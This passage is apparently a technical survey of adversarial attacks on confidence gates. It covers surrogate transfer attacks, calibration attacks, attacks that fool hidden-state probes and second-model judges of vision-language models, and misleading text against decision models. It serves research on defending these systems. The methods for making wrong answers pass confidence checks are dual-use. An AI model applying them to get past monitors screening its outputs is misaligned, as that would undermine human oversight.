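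Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, apply this lesson to training a defence. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, a verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack searches for images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and whose true class the verifier fails to recognise. The verifier learns to recover the true labels of these images. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer. The thresholds reject about 5% of clean images.

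They attacked each detector directly and measured the share of successful targeted attacks that it let through. These are results for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Detector | Attacks let through |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.4% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, computed from hidden activations | 100.0% |
| Verifier | 57.2% |

The improvement comes almost entirely from training against the adaptive attack. In a separate comparison, removing this training raised the verifier's rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The paper's other main idea, making the training attacks imitate the target class's typical internal activations, improved accuracy on clean images but made the verifier easier to fool.

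Two other L∞ attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate, about 57%. An L2 attack with a budget of 3.0 succeeded 95.6% of the time. This may be partly because its budget was larger, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of only 1.74. Even so, the verifier offers little protection against an attacker who isn't limited to the kind of change it was trained on.

The 57% rate is also likely an underestimate for L∞ attacks, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far fix one target class in advance for each attack. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes, as in MaxConfidence, would do at least as well on every image.

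## An attacker who can only study a surrogate model

The attacks on CCAT and on the verifier used the defended network's own weights. An attacker without them can train a surrogate model on similar data, attack the surrogate, and submit the altered input to the victim, the classifier they want to fool. The attack transfers if the input fools the victim too. In Biggio and colleagues' work on PDF malware detectors, attacks made with a surrogate were nearly as effective as attacks made with knowledge of the detector itself.

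An attack that stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary may fail on the target model if the two classifiers differ even slightly. Moving the input further, until the surrogate misclassifies it with high confidence, allows for some difference between them. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the extra distance needed.

### The cosine between two weight vectors

Let the victim be a two-class linear classifier with score w·x + b, which is positive when its answer is right. The surrogate has weights ŵ. As before, the best L2 attack on the surrogate is δ = −ε · ŵ / ‖ŵ‖₂. The same change shifts the victim's score by

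w·δ = −ε · (w·ŵ) / ‖ŵ‖₂ = −ε ‖w‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. An attacker who knew w would get the full ε‖w‖₂, so the cosine is the fraction of the attack that survives the transfer.

Suppose both classifiers have weights of norm 10 and give the input a score of 1, and the cosine is 0.5. Each 0.1 of budget then lowers the surrogate's score by 1 but the victim's by only 0.5:

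| Budget ε | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's wrong-class confidence | Victim's score | Victim's wrong-class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | −3 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.73 |
| 0.64 | −5.4 | 0.996 | −2.2 | 0.90 |

An attack that only reaches the surrogate's boundary, at ε = 0.1, fails because the victim's boundary lies at 0.2 in this direction. An attack with ε = 0.4 succeeds if the victim cannot abstain. If the victim has a confidence threshold of 0.9, the attacker needs ε = 0.64, twice the 0.32 needed with the victim's own weights. This ratio is 1/cos θ at every threshold. If the cosine is zero, no ε is large enough, and if it is negative, the attack makes the victim more confident in the right answer.

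The surrogate's confidence matters here only because it indicates how far the input has moved. Multiplying the surrogate's weights and constant by ten would make it far more confident in every answer without changing δ or its effect on the victim.

Under an L∞ budget, the attack depends on the signs of the surrogate's weights, and a few wrong signs can greatly weaken it. If the victim's weights are (3, 1) and the surrogate's are (3, −1), the cosine similarity between them is 0.8, so an L2 attack keeps 80% of its effect. An L∞ attack moves the second feature the wrong way and shifts the victim's score by 2ε, instead of the 4ε it would achieve with the correct signs.

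### Digits and Android apps

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula, with gradients of the loss in place of weights. For a nonlinear score, the formula is an approximation that works best when the gradient changes little within the budget.

They tested it on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. The victims and surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic and ridge classifiers (both linear), and neural networks with two hidden layers. Each type had a strongly regularised version and a weakly regularised one, which they call low and high complexity. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and the attacker never queried the victim. The attacker used projected gradient ascent to maximise the surrogate's score within an L2 budget of up to 5. They repeated everything ten times with different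 splits of the data.

When the cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients on unaltered images was high, attacks computed on the surrogate resembled those computed on the victim, and the victim's error rate came closer to its error rate under a white-box attack. An attacker can't calculate this cosine without the victim's gradient, but can choose a kind of surrogate that tends to have a high one.

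Attacks transferred better when they were computed on strongly regularised surrogates. For every type of classifier on MNIST, the statistical test gave a p-value below 0.01, which with ten repetitions means that the strongly regularised version did better in all ten. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother functions, which change less when the training data change. A weakly regularised surrogate's function has many small bumps, and the attack can stop on one that the victim's function lacks. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference.

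Strong regularisation also helped victim models, because it made their gradients smaller and so reduced the shift that any attack could cause. Random forests have no gradients to follow, but attacks computed on other classifiers still worked on them. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The second dataset, Drebin, contains Android apps described by the permissions, web addresses and other features they include. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none. The main results held, although strongly regularised logistic and neural-network surrogates had a slightly weaker advantage (p = 0.02, or nine wins out of ten). Random forests resisted much better, because changing only a few features rarely affects every tree.

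These experiments are good evidence about how to choose a surrogate, but they don't test whether more confident attacks transfer better. Demontis and colleagues treated that as widely acknowledged and used only maximum-confidence attacks.

### A required lead on the surrogate

Carlini and Wagner had tested it directly. Their attack on a chosen wrong class j minimises the size of the change together with the loss

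max( max_{i≠j} z_i − z_j, −κ ).

The loss falls as the logit of class j rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes, and stops falling once the margin between them reaches κ. This confidence setting defaults to 0 in CleverHans. With ten classes, reaching a margin of κ = 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.94, and κ = 10 at least 0.9996.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, then tested adversarial examples made for one network on the other. The success rate rose linearly as κ, the required lead in logits, went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. About half of that rise came after κ = 10, where the surrogate's confidence was already almost 1. The logit lead therefore still predicted transfer after the probability had stopped being informative.

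They then replaced the second network with one trained by defensive distillation, which works as follows:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

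The second network learns logits about T times as large as usual to compensate for the division. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The gradient then usually rounds to zero, an example of gradient masking. But Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack still worked, and the temperature didn't affect the size of the change it needed.

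A transferred attack needs no gradient from the defended network. Attacks built on the ordinary network succeeded against the distilled one 100% of the time at κ = 40, twice the lead needed against the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner don't report how confident the distilled network was in its wrong answers, but with logits that large, most of those answers would probably have passed any confidence threshold.

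As in the linear example, a larger κ requires a larger change to the image, and Carlini and Wagner didn't hold the size of the change fixed. Their result shows that going further past the surrogate's boundary helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of higher confidence from the effect of a larger change.

### Commercial vision services in 2022

Distance seemed the more important of the two when Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They started from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet classes and combined nine attacks with surrogates trained in different ways, for a total of 180 settings.

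These services return several labels with scores, so Mao and colleagues ignored labels scoring below 50% on Google and AWS and below 10% on the other two. They then recorded whether the correct label was missing and whether the surrogate's wrong label was present. The first two columns are averages over attacks on ResNet surrogates, and the last comes from adding or subtracting 0.1 at random from every pixel value, with up to 1,000 tries to fool the surrogate:

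| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present | Correct label missing, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Random changes did better than many gradient attacks with the same L∞ budget. Moving every pixel to the limit gives the largest possible L2 norm, and across the attacks the correlation between the L2 norm and the rate of missing labels was above 0.8. The three attacks that minimise the size of the change, including Carlini and Wagner's with κ = 0, did worst on that measure.

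A missing label isn't necessarily a failure for a service that may decline to answer. Heavy noise can push every score below the threshold without making any wrong label confident. The column for the surrogate's wrong label is closer to what an attacker facing a confidence threshold wants, although the correct label can appear alongside the wrong one. The rates in that column are much lower.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect of κ. Across all their attacks, the lead in logits on the surrogate didn't reliably predict success (p = 0.303), but the lead in probability did (p = 0.002). With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 didn't improve the attacks on AWS. They conclude that the logit lead is a poor measure because it depends on the scale of the logits, which varies between surrogates. This agrees with the linear case, where multiplying the surrogate's weights by ten changes its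 confidence but not the attack.

The test at κ = 60 and above doesn't contradict Carlini and Wagner, because their gains had all come by κ = 40. The finding about probability is harder to reconcile with their results. With two classes, the lead in probability is already 0.995 at a logit lead of 6, so if only probability mattered, a larger logit lead would add almost nothing. However, Mao and colleagues pooled attacks that differ in many other ways, including the size of the change.

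### More lead within the same budget

A cleaner test changes only the attacker's loss, keeping the budget and the surrogate fixed. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Logit Margin Matters*, using targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255.

With the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient fades as the attack succeeds, the lead stopped growing at about 10. They therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before computing the loss, much as Yu and colleagues rescale them. With T = 5, a lead of 6 over a single rival becomes 1.2, which raises the rival's probability from 0.0025 to 0.23, and the attack keeps widening the lead. These are the success rates after 300 steps against a ResNet-50 surrogate, for three victims:

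| Temperature T | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| 1 (standard loss) | 42.7% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 67.7% | 53.9% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 61.9% | 10.7% |

The surrogate was already almost certain of the wrong class at T = 1, so its confidence can't explain the rise from 29.1% to 66.1% on VGG-16. An attacker with only a surrogate has to continue past the confidence threshold where a white-box attacker can stop, and therefore does better by maximising the lead than by maximising the probability.

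The success rate drops slightly at very high temperatures. Weng and colleagues show that the attack then does little more than raise the chosen class's logit, and almost nothing to stop the other classes' logits from rising too. The best temperature also depends on the surrogate, so an attacker who can't test against the victim has to guess it. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded 7.8% of the time at T = 5 and 14.5% at T = 50.

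Part of the improvement comes from targeting difficult classes. When the attacker targeted the class that ranked second on the original image, T = 5 raised the success rate from 77.4% to 91.3%. For the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, it raised the rate from 7.0% to 58.8%. An attacker who only needs some confident wrong answer can choose an easier class, and so benefits less from the extra lead.

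None of these figures measures the victim's confidence. Weng and colleagues also tested the attack with T = 5 on Google Cloud Vision, where it produced the chosen label on 15 of 100 images. They don't report a result for the standard loss, so this test doesn't settle the disagreement with Mao and colleagues either.

### When extra confidence fits only the surrogate

Even with linear classifiers, the most confident attack on a surrogate may not be the best attack on the victim. Suppose the surrogate has weights (4, 3), the victim has weights (4, 0), both give the input a score of 1, and the L2 budget is 1. These are two ways to spend it:

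| Change δ | Surrogate's wrong-class confidence | Victim's wrong-class confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The second change is the best attack on the surrogate, but it uses part of the budget on a feature that doesn't affect the victim's output. A threshold of 0.92 would reject the second change and accept the first. While budget remains, moving further against the surrogate's weights helps against both classifiers. Once the budget is used up, the attacker can gain confidence on the surrogate only by changing direction, and the new direction may work less well against the victim.

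*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes the same problem in image networks: if a surrogate is sensitive to too many pixels, the attack may rely on some that the victim smooths or ignores, and much of the change then has no effect. A surrogate's peculiarities can come from chance alone. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same design and training data but different random initial weights, and found noticeable differences in how well attacks on them transferred to 100 other networks.

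Attacking several surrogates at once reduces the problem. In the example, a second surrogate with weights (4, −3) would cancel the misleading feature, because the two surrogates' weights average to the victim's (4, 0). *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) combines this idea with a search for flat optima, where small differences between networks should weaken the attack less than at a narrow peak.

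*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested six commercial models that accept images and text, and its results suggest that long searches bring diminishing returns. The average success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400 and recovered to 84.5% after 500. With 100 image pairs per model, this looks more like a plateau than a decline. The experiment varied the number of steps rather than confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of confidence.

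Adversarially trained surrogates may help the attacker because they have fewer peculiarities for an attack to exploit. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on them transfer better than attacks on ordinary networks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) finds the same for targeted attacks on surrogates trained against very small changes. Its method, which attacks parts of the image as well as the whole, raised the success rate from 23.2% to 41.6% when the surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained this way and the victim was Swin, a network with a very different design.

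However, a more robust surrogate isn't necessarily a better one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found no consistent relation between that accuracy and transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. Because all 68 networks were defended, this result doesn't rule out that defended networks make better surrogates than ordinary ones.

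Mao and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates are not always better. Against a VGG-16 victim, a 34-layer ResNet was a better surrogate than an 18-layer or 50-layer one. Demontis and colleagues had varied regularisation rather than depth, on tasks that even a linear classifier can handle. On the ten-class photographs, a two-layer network like theirs was only about 15% accurate, so it is a poor guide to what any accurate victim has learned.

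## Confidence gates on vision-language and text models

A confidence gate is a confidence threshold that controls whether a system acts on a model's answer. Newer gates check the answers of models that describe images or classify text, and some use a confidence measure other than the softmax.

Every model makes mistakes, and the confidence gate is meant to filter them out. An attacker can therefore leave a wrong answer unchanged and raise only its confidence so that it passes the gate.

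### Mistakes that only need more confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) uses this idea in an attack. The attack moves each image a step along the signs of the gradient, raising confidence in the predicted class if the classifier is wrong and lowering it if the classifier is right. If a step would change the label, the attack shortens it and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual.

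Making an existing mistake more confident takes a smaller change than turning a correct answer into an equally confident mistake. With two classes, a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 when its score is 2.20 past the boundary. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.6 is already 0.41 past it, so its score must move another 1.79. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 starts on the other side of the boundary, so its score must move 4.39, which takes about 2.5 times the budget against a linear classifier.

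The linear theory guarantees finding the best point for only half of this attack. Raising the probability of a wrong class j means maximising log p_j, which is concave. The inputs on which j has the highest logit form a convex set, so gradient ascent still finds the best point when the label must stay the same. Lowering the confidence of a right answer means minimising a concave function, and with three or more classes that search can get stuck, as the untargeted attack did.

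The attack also can't push the failure rate above the classifier's ordinary error rate, because it creates no new mistakes. MaxConfidence does at least as well on every image, since it also tries the other wrong classes. But even when the failure rate is low, most of the answers a gate accepts may be wrong if the attack gets a few wrong answers accepted and most right ones declined.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ImageNet classifiers. With access to the weights, they changed each pixel value by at most 0.005, little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Without access, they used ten surrogate models and changes of up to 0.05. Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet, a compact classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The attack needs the true labels to decide whether to raise or lower the classifier's confidence on each image, although predictions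 from another accurate model could be used as estimates of those labels.

### The risk-coverage curve

The usual measure of this damage is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) against coverage (the share of all answers that are accepted) as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

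Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right, and its two mistakes have the lowest confidence. An attack that preserves every label then gives those two the highest confidence:

| Coverage | Risk before the attack | Risk after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Area under the curve | 0.03 | 0.49 |

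If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the area would be about 0.20, equal to the error rate. After the attack, the operator would do better to accept answers at random than by confidence.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can miss attacks that move all of them together. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four attacks that keep the label:

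- An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class.
- A maximum-miscalibration attack raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones.
- A random-confidence attack moves each answer towards a randomly chosen confidence.

Suppose an overconfidence attack raises the model's confidence in every answer to between 0.95 and 0.99 without changing how the answers rank by confidence. The risk-coverage curve stays the same, but a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.9 now accepts every mistake. The attacker doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. A success-fail curve would show the failure, because it keeps the threshold fixed while the attack changes the inputs.

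Obadinma and colleagues measure the damage by expected calibration error. This sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. They prove that a maximum-miscalibration attack on a classifier with K classes and accuracy q can raise this error to at most

1 − q/K.

At that limit, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1, which gives a gap of 1, and every right answer has a confidence of just over 1/K, which gives a gap of about 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes and 80% accuracy, the limit is 0.992. This is the worst case with an unlimited budget, so it doesn't predict what an attacker can do with a small one.

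### A gate behind a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence of four such models: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used three sets of questions about images (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE). For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they chose 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly.

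The attacker had the model's weights and could change only the image, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack had to leave the model's answer unchanged, character for character. It searched for 15 gradient steps and considered only images on which every token (word or word fragment) of the answer had a logit at least 1 higher than any alternative. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then had the model generate each answer again and discarded the 41 of 12,000 items where it differed.

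They tested seven measures of confidence. One was the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Others came from probes, small networks trained to predict from the model's hidden activations whether an answer is correct. On clean images, the median AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the combination. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in every combination, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones.

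A real attacker may not know which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who assumed that confident answers were right and hesitant ones wrong, then lowered confidence in the former and raised it in the latter. For the two probes tested this way, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This makes sense because exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives 0.2, so a better original confidence measure is more useful to this attacker.

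### Attacking the token probability or the gate itself

The gate in their main test combined several of the hidden-state measures. They set its threshold on clean data so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers, then kept it fixed during two attacks. One attack changed the image to move the probability of the answer's tokens, without using the gate. The other followed the gradient of the gate's score.

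The token-probability attack was enough to do serious harm. In the worst combination, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously declined. With 500 wrong answers, 450 of them previously declined, that is about 380 newly accepted mistakes.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues adjusted the results to each model's natural error rate to judge the practical effect. Under the token-probability attack, the accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers as a whole in 8 of the 12 combinations, so an operator would have done better without a gate in those cases. Under the attack on the gate itself, the same was true in all 12.

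The theory of maximum-confidence attacks explains why the second attack should do more damage. Among the allowed images, the one with the highest gate score passes every threshold that any of them could pass. The same is true of wrong-class confidence, and the score doesn't have to be a probability. Raising the token probability helps the attacker only to the extent that it also raises the gate's score.

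In practice, however, the gradient of the gate's own score isn't always the best one for an attack to follow. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output that decides whether to decline, and did more damage by following the gradient of the softmax confidence than by following that of the separate output. The right goal is still the highest gate score, but the gradient of another quantity may be more useful for reaching it.

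Across the 12 combinations, the attack raised the average area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.30 to 0.80. With half the answers wrong, a perfect confidence ranking would give an area of 0.15, a random one 0.50 and the worst possible one 0.85, so the attack came close to the maximum damage. These areas are for the balanced test sets and would be lower in ordinary use. If only 20% of answers were wrong, even the worst ranking would give an area of about 0.52.

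For example, 74.4% of the answers accepted from InternVL at a single threshold on the balanced POPE set were right before the attack, and 18.2% were right after it. The gate also rejected most right answers before the attack if it accepted 50 of the 500 wrong ones, because an accuracy of 74.4% would then mean that it accepted only about 145 of the 500 right ones.

### How much can a defender fix?

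These attacks leave the model's answer unchanged, but they can change its output probabilities a great deal. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether those changes explain why the probes fail. They limited the change in the model's full next-token distribution to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2 nats, where zero means the two distributions are identical. Under this limit, the attacks still did an average of 62% of the original damage to one of the probes, and its AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all 12 combinations. With a limit of 0.05 nats, it stayed below 0.5 in only four. A probe can therefore fail without a large change in the model's output, but for most of the models a very small change wasn't enough.

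No probe trained on attacked images was both useful and robust. On Gemma and POPE, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629. The probes read the activations of a fixed model, so the experiment provides little evidence about what retraining the model itself could achieve.

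Using a second model to judge the first one's answers worked better when the attack targeted only the first model. Over 12 pairs of models, the second model's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images made to attack the first model. The AUROC fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had access to its gradients. The second model mainly adds another system that the attacker must get access to.

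Most of these results are lower bounds on the possible damage, because the attack ran only one 15-step search per image. Longer or repeated searches did more damage in the earlier experiments with image classifiers. However, the attacker needs the model's weights and a separate search for each image, and the altered images rarely worked on other models. Saving the altered images as JPEG files at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attacker could move confidence by between a quarter and two-thirds. Two of the four models also resisted the attack on their hidden-state probes when their answers were long.

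### Why text has no convex budget

Gates on text models face a different kind of attacker, who adds text to the input. A word is either present or absent, whereas a pixel can take any value within the attacker's budget, up to rounding. The midpoint of two altered images is therefore another image, but there is usually no sentence halfway between two different sentences.

This invalidates the linear proof even for a linear classifier, because the proof requires every point on the line between two allowed inputs to be allowed. Without those points, the attacker can't take a first small step towards a better input.

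Suppose a linear classifier that counts words gives the true class and two wrong classes, A and B, the same logit, so each has a probability of 0.33. The attacker wants A and may add either or both of two words. The first word lowers B's logit by 3 relative to A's but raises the true class's by 2. The second does the reverse.

| Words added | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 |
| First only | 0.12 |
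| Second only | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.58 |

An attacker who adds one word at a time and keeps only improvements makes no progress. If it were possible to add half a word, adding half of each would give A a probability of 0.45, and gradient ascent would then raise it to 0.58. The earlier attack on PDF detectors didn't have this problem because, with two classes, each keyword changed a single score by a fixed amount.

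The guarantee for MaxConfidence requires an optimal search for each class, but not a convex budget. For text, this search could mean trying every allowed addition, which is rarely feasible.

The recent studies of text gates therefore don't test the linear guarantee. Most of their attacks also don't try to maximise confidence, so the reported failure rates are only lower bounds.

### Gates on text and decision models

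A decision model chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each. *JevBreak*, which earlier showed how failed attacks can flood a review queue, also measured how often successful ones got past a threshold of 0.85. Each attempt aimed at one chosen wrong answer. These are the results for decisions that the model had originally made with a confidence of at least 0.85:

| Systems | Attempts that gave a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.85 |
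|---|---|
| JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, strands-2B, clef | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| decider-4b, gpt-6-luna | about one in five |
| GLiNER2.5 | nearly nine in ten |

The low rates in the first row are weak evidence of safety. The search stopped once the model confirmed the chosen wrong answer, without trying to raise the model's confidence in it. It therefore resembles a minimum-distance attack, which a threshold is good at stopping. The median confidence of the changed answers was between 0.61 and 0.75 on those four systems, and 0.99 on GLiNER2.5.

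The rates also count each targeted wrong answer as a separate attack. If a question has five wrong answers and the attacker can get only one of them past the threshold, the success rate on that question is 20%, even though an attacker who will accept any wrong answer succeeds every time.

High confidence on the original input protected some models more than others. On JEV, the share of attacks that changed the answer fell from 62% for the closest decisions to 21% for the clearest ones. A linear classifier would behave similarly, since a larger lead takes a larger change to overcome. On gpt-6-luna, the share fell only from 89% to 84%, so the size of the lead barely predicted how easily text could reverse the decision.

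*Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confidence ranks attacked answers below clean ones, and how well a confidence gate stops them, on five systems that sort news articles into four topics. On four of the five, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90, so an attacked answer usually had lower confidence than a clean one. The gate sent at most 5% of a separate set of clean answers to review. On the three systems accessed through a provider's interface, it missed 51% to 70% of the attacks that changed the answer.

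An invented example shows how both results can be true. Of 100 clean answers, 90 have a confidence of 0.99, five have 0.75 and five have 0.60. Every attacked answer has 0.80. The AUROC is 0.90, because an attacked answer has lower confidence than 90 of the 100 clean ones. But a gate that declines only five clean answers must accept those at 0.75, so it also accepts every attacked answer. To stop the attacks, the operator would have to review ten clean answers instead of five.

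When the added text was meant to raise confidence as well as change the answer, the gates on those three systems missed 99% to 100% of the successful attacks, even though the AUROC was still between 0.70 and 0.79. Text found by a search for high confidence worked about as well. This is the closest these text studies come to a maximum-confidence attack.

A stricter threshold can even make the accepted answers less accurate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, tested four decision models on 1,440 short browser tasks with two types of misleading text, which they fixed in advance and didn't tune for confidence. These are the results for Jev 1.13:

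| Input | Accepted at t = 0.8 | Wrong among accepted | Accepted at t = 0.95 | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,251 | 0.7% | 1,091 | 0.2% |
| Misleading text, type 1 | 924 | 75.3% | 484 | 95.9% |
| Misleading text, type 2 | 700 | 83.7% | 350 | 90.6% |

On attacked inputs, raising the threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones. The failure rate still fell, from 48% to 32% for the first type and from 41% to 22% for the second, because a stricter threshold can never accept more wrong answers. The success rate on clean inputs also fell, from 86% to 76%. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a mistake does. The failure rate alone doesn't show that nearly all the accepted answers on attacked inputs were wrong. Risk on attacked inputs does show this, but used alone it would make the stricter threshold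 look worse.

Accepting only answers with confidence of at least 0.8 let through more than half of the wrong answers in six of the eight combinations of model and text type. The threshold stopped more than half of them in the other two, Jev 1.14 with the first type and OpenAI's Luna Decisions with the second.

Jev 1.13 was tested in both this study and *JevBreak*, with very different results. In *JevBreak*, at most 4.9% of attempts on the model's confident decisions passed a threshold of 0.85. Li and colleagues found that between 43% and 46% of the tasks it had answered correctly ended in a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.8. The small difference in thresholds can't explain the gap, since hundreds of these wrong answers passed even at 0.95. The tasks and the added text also differed, so the low rate in *JevBreak* isn't a fixed property of the model. An operator would need to test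 the gate on the decisions it will handle.
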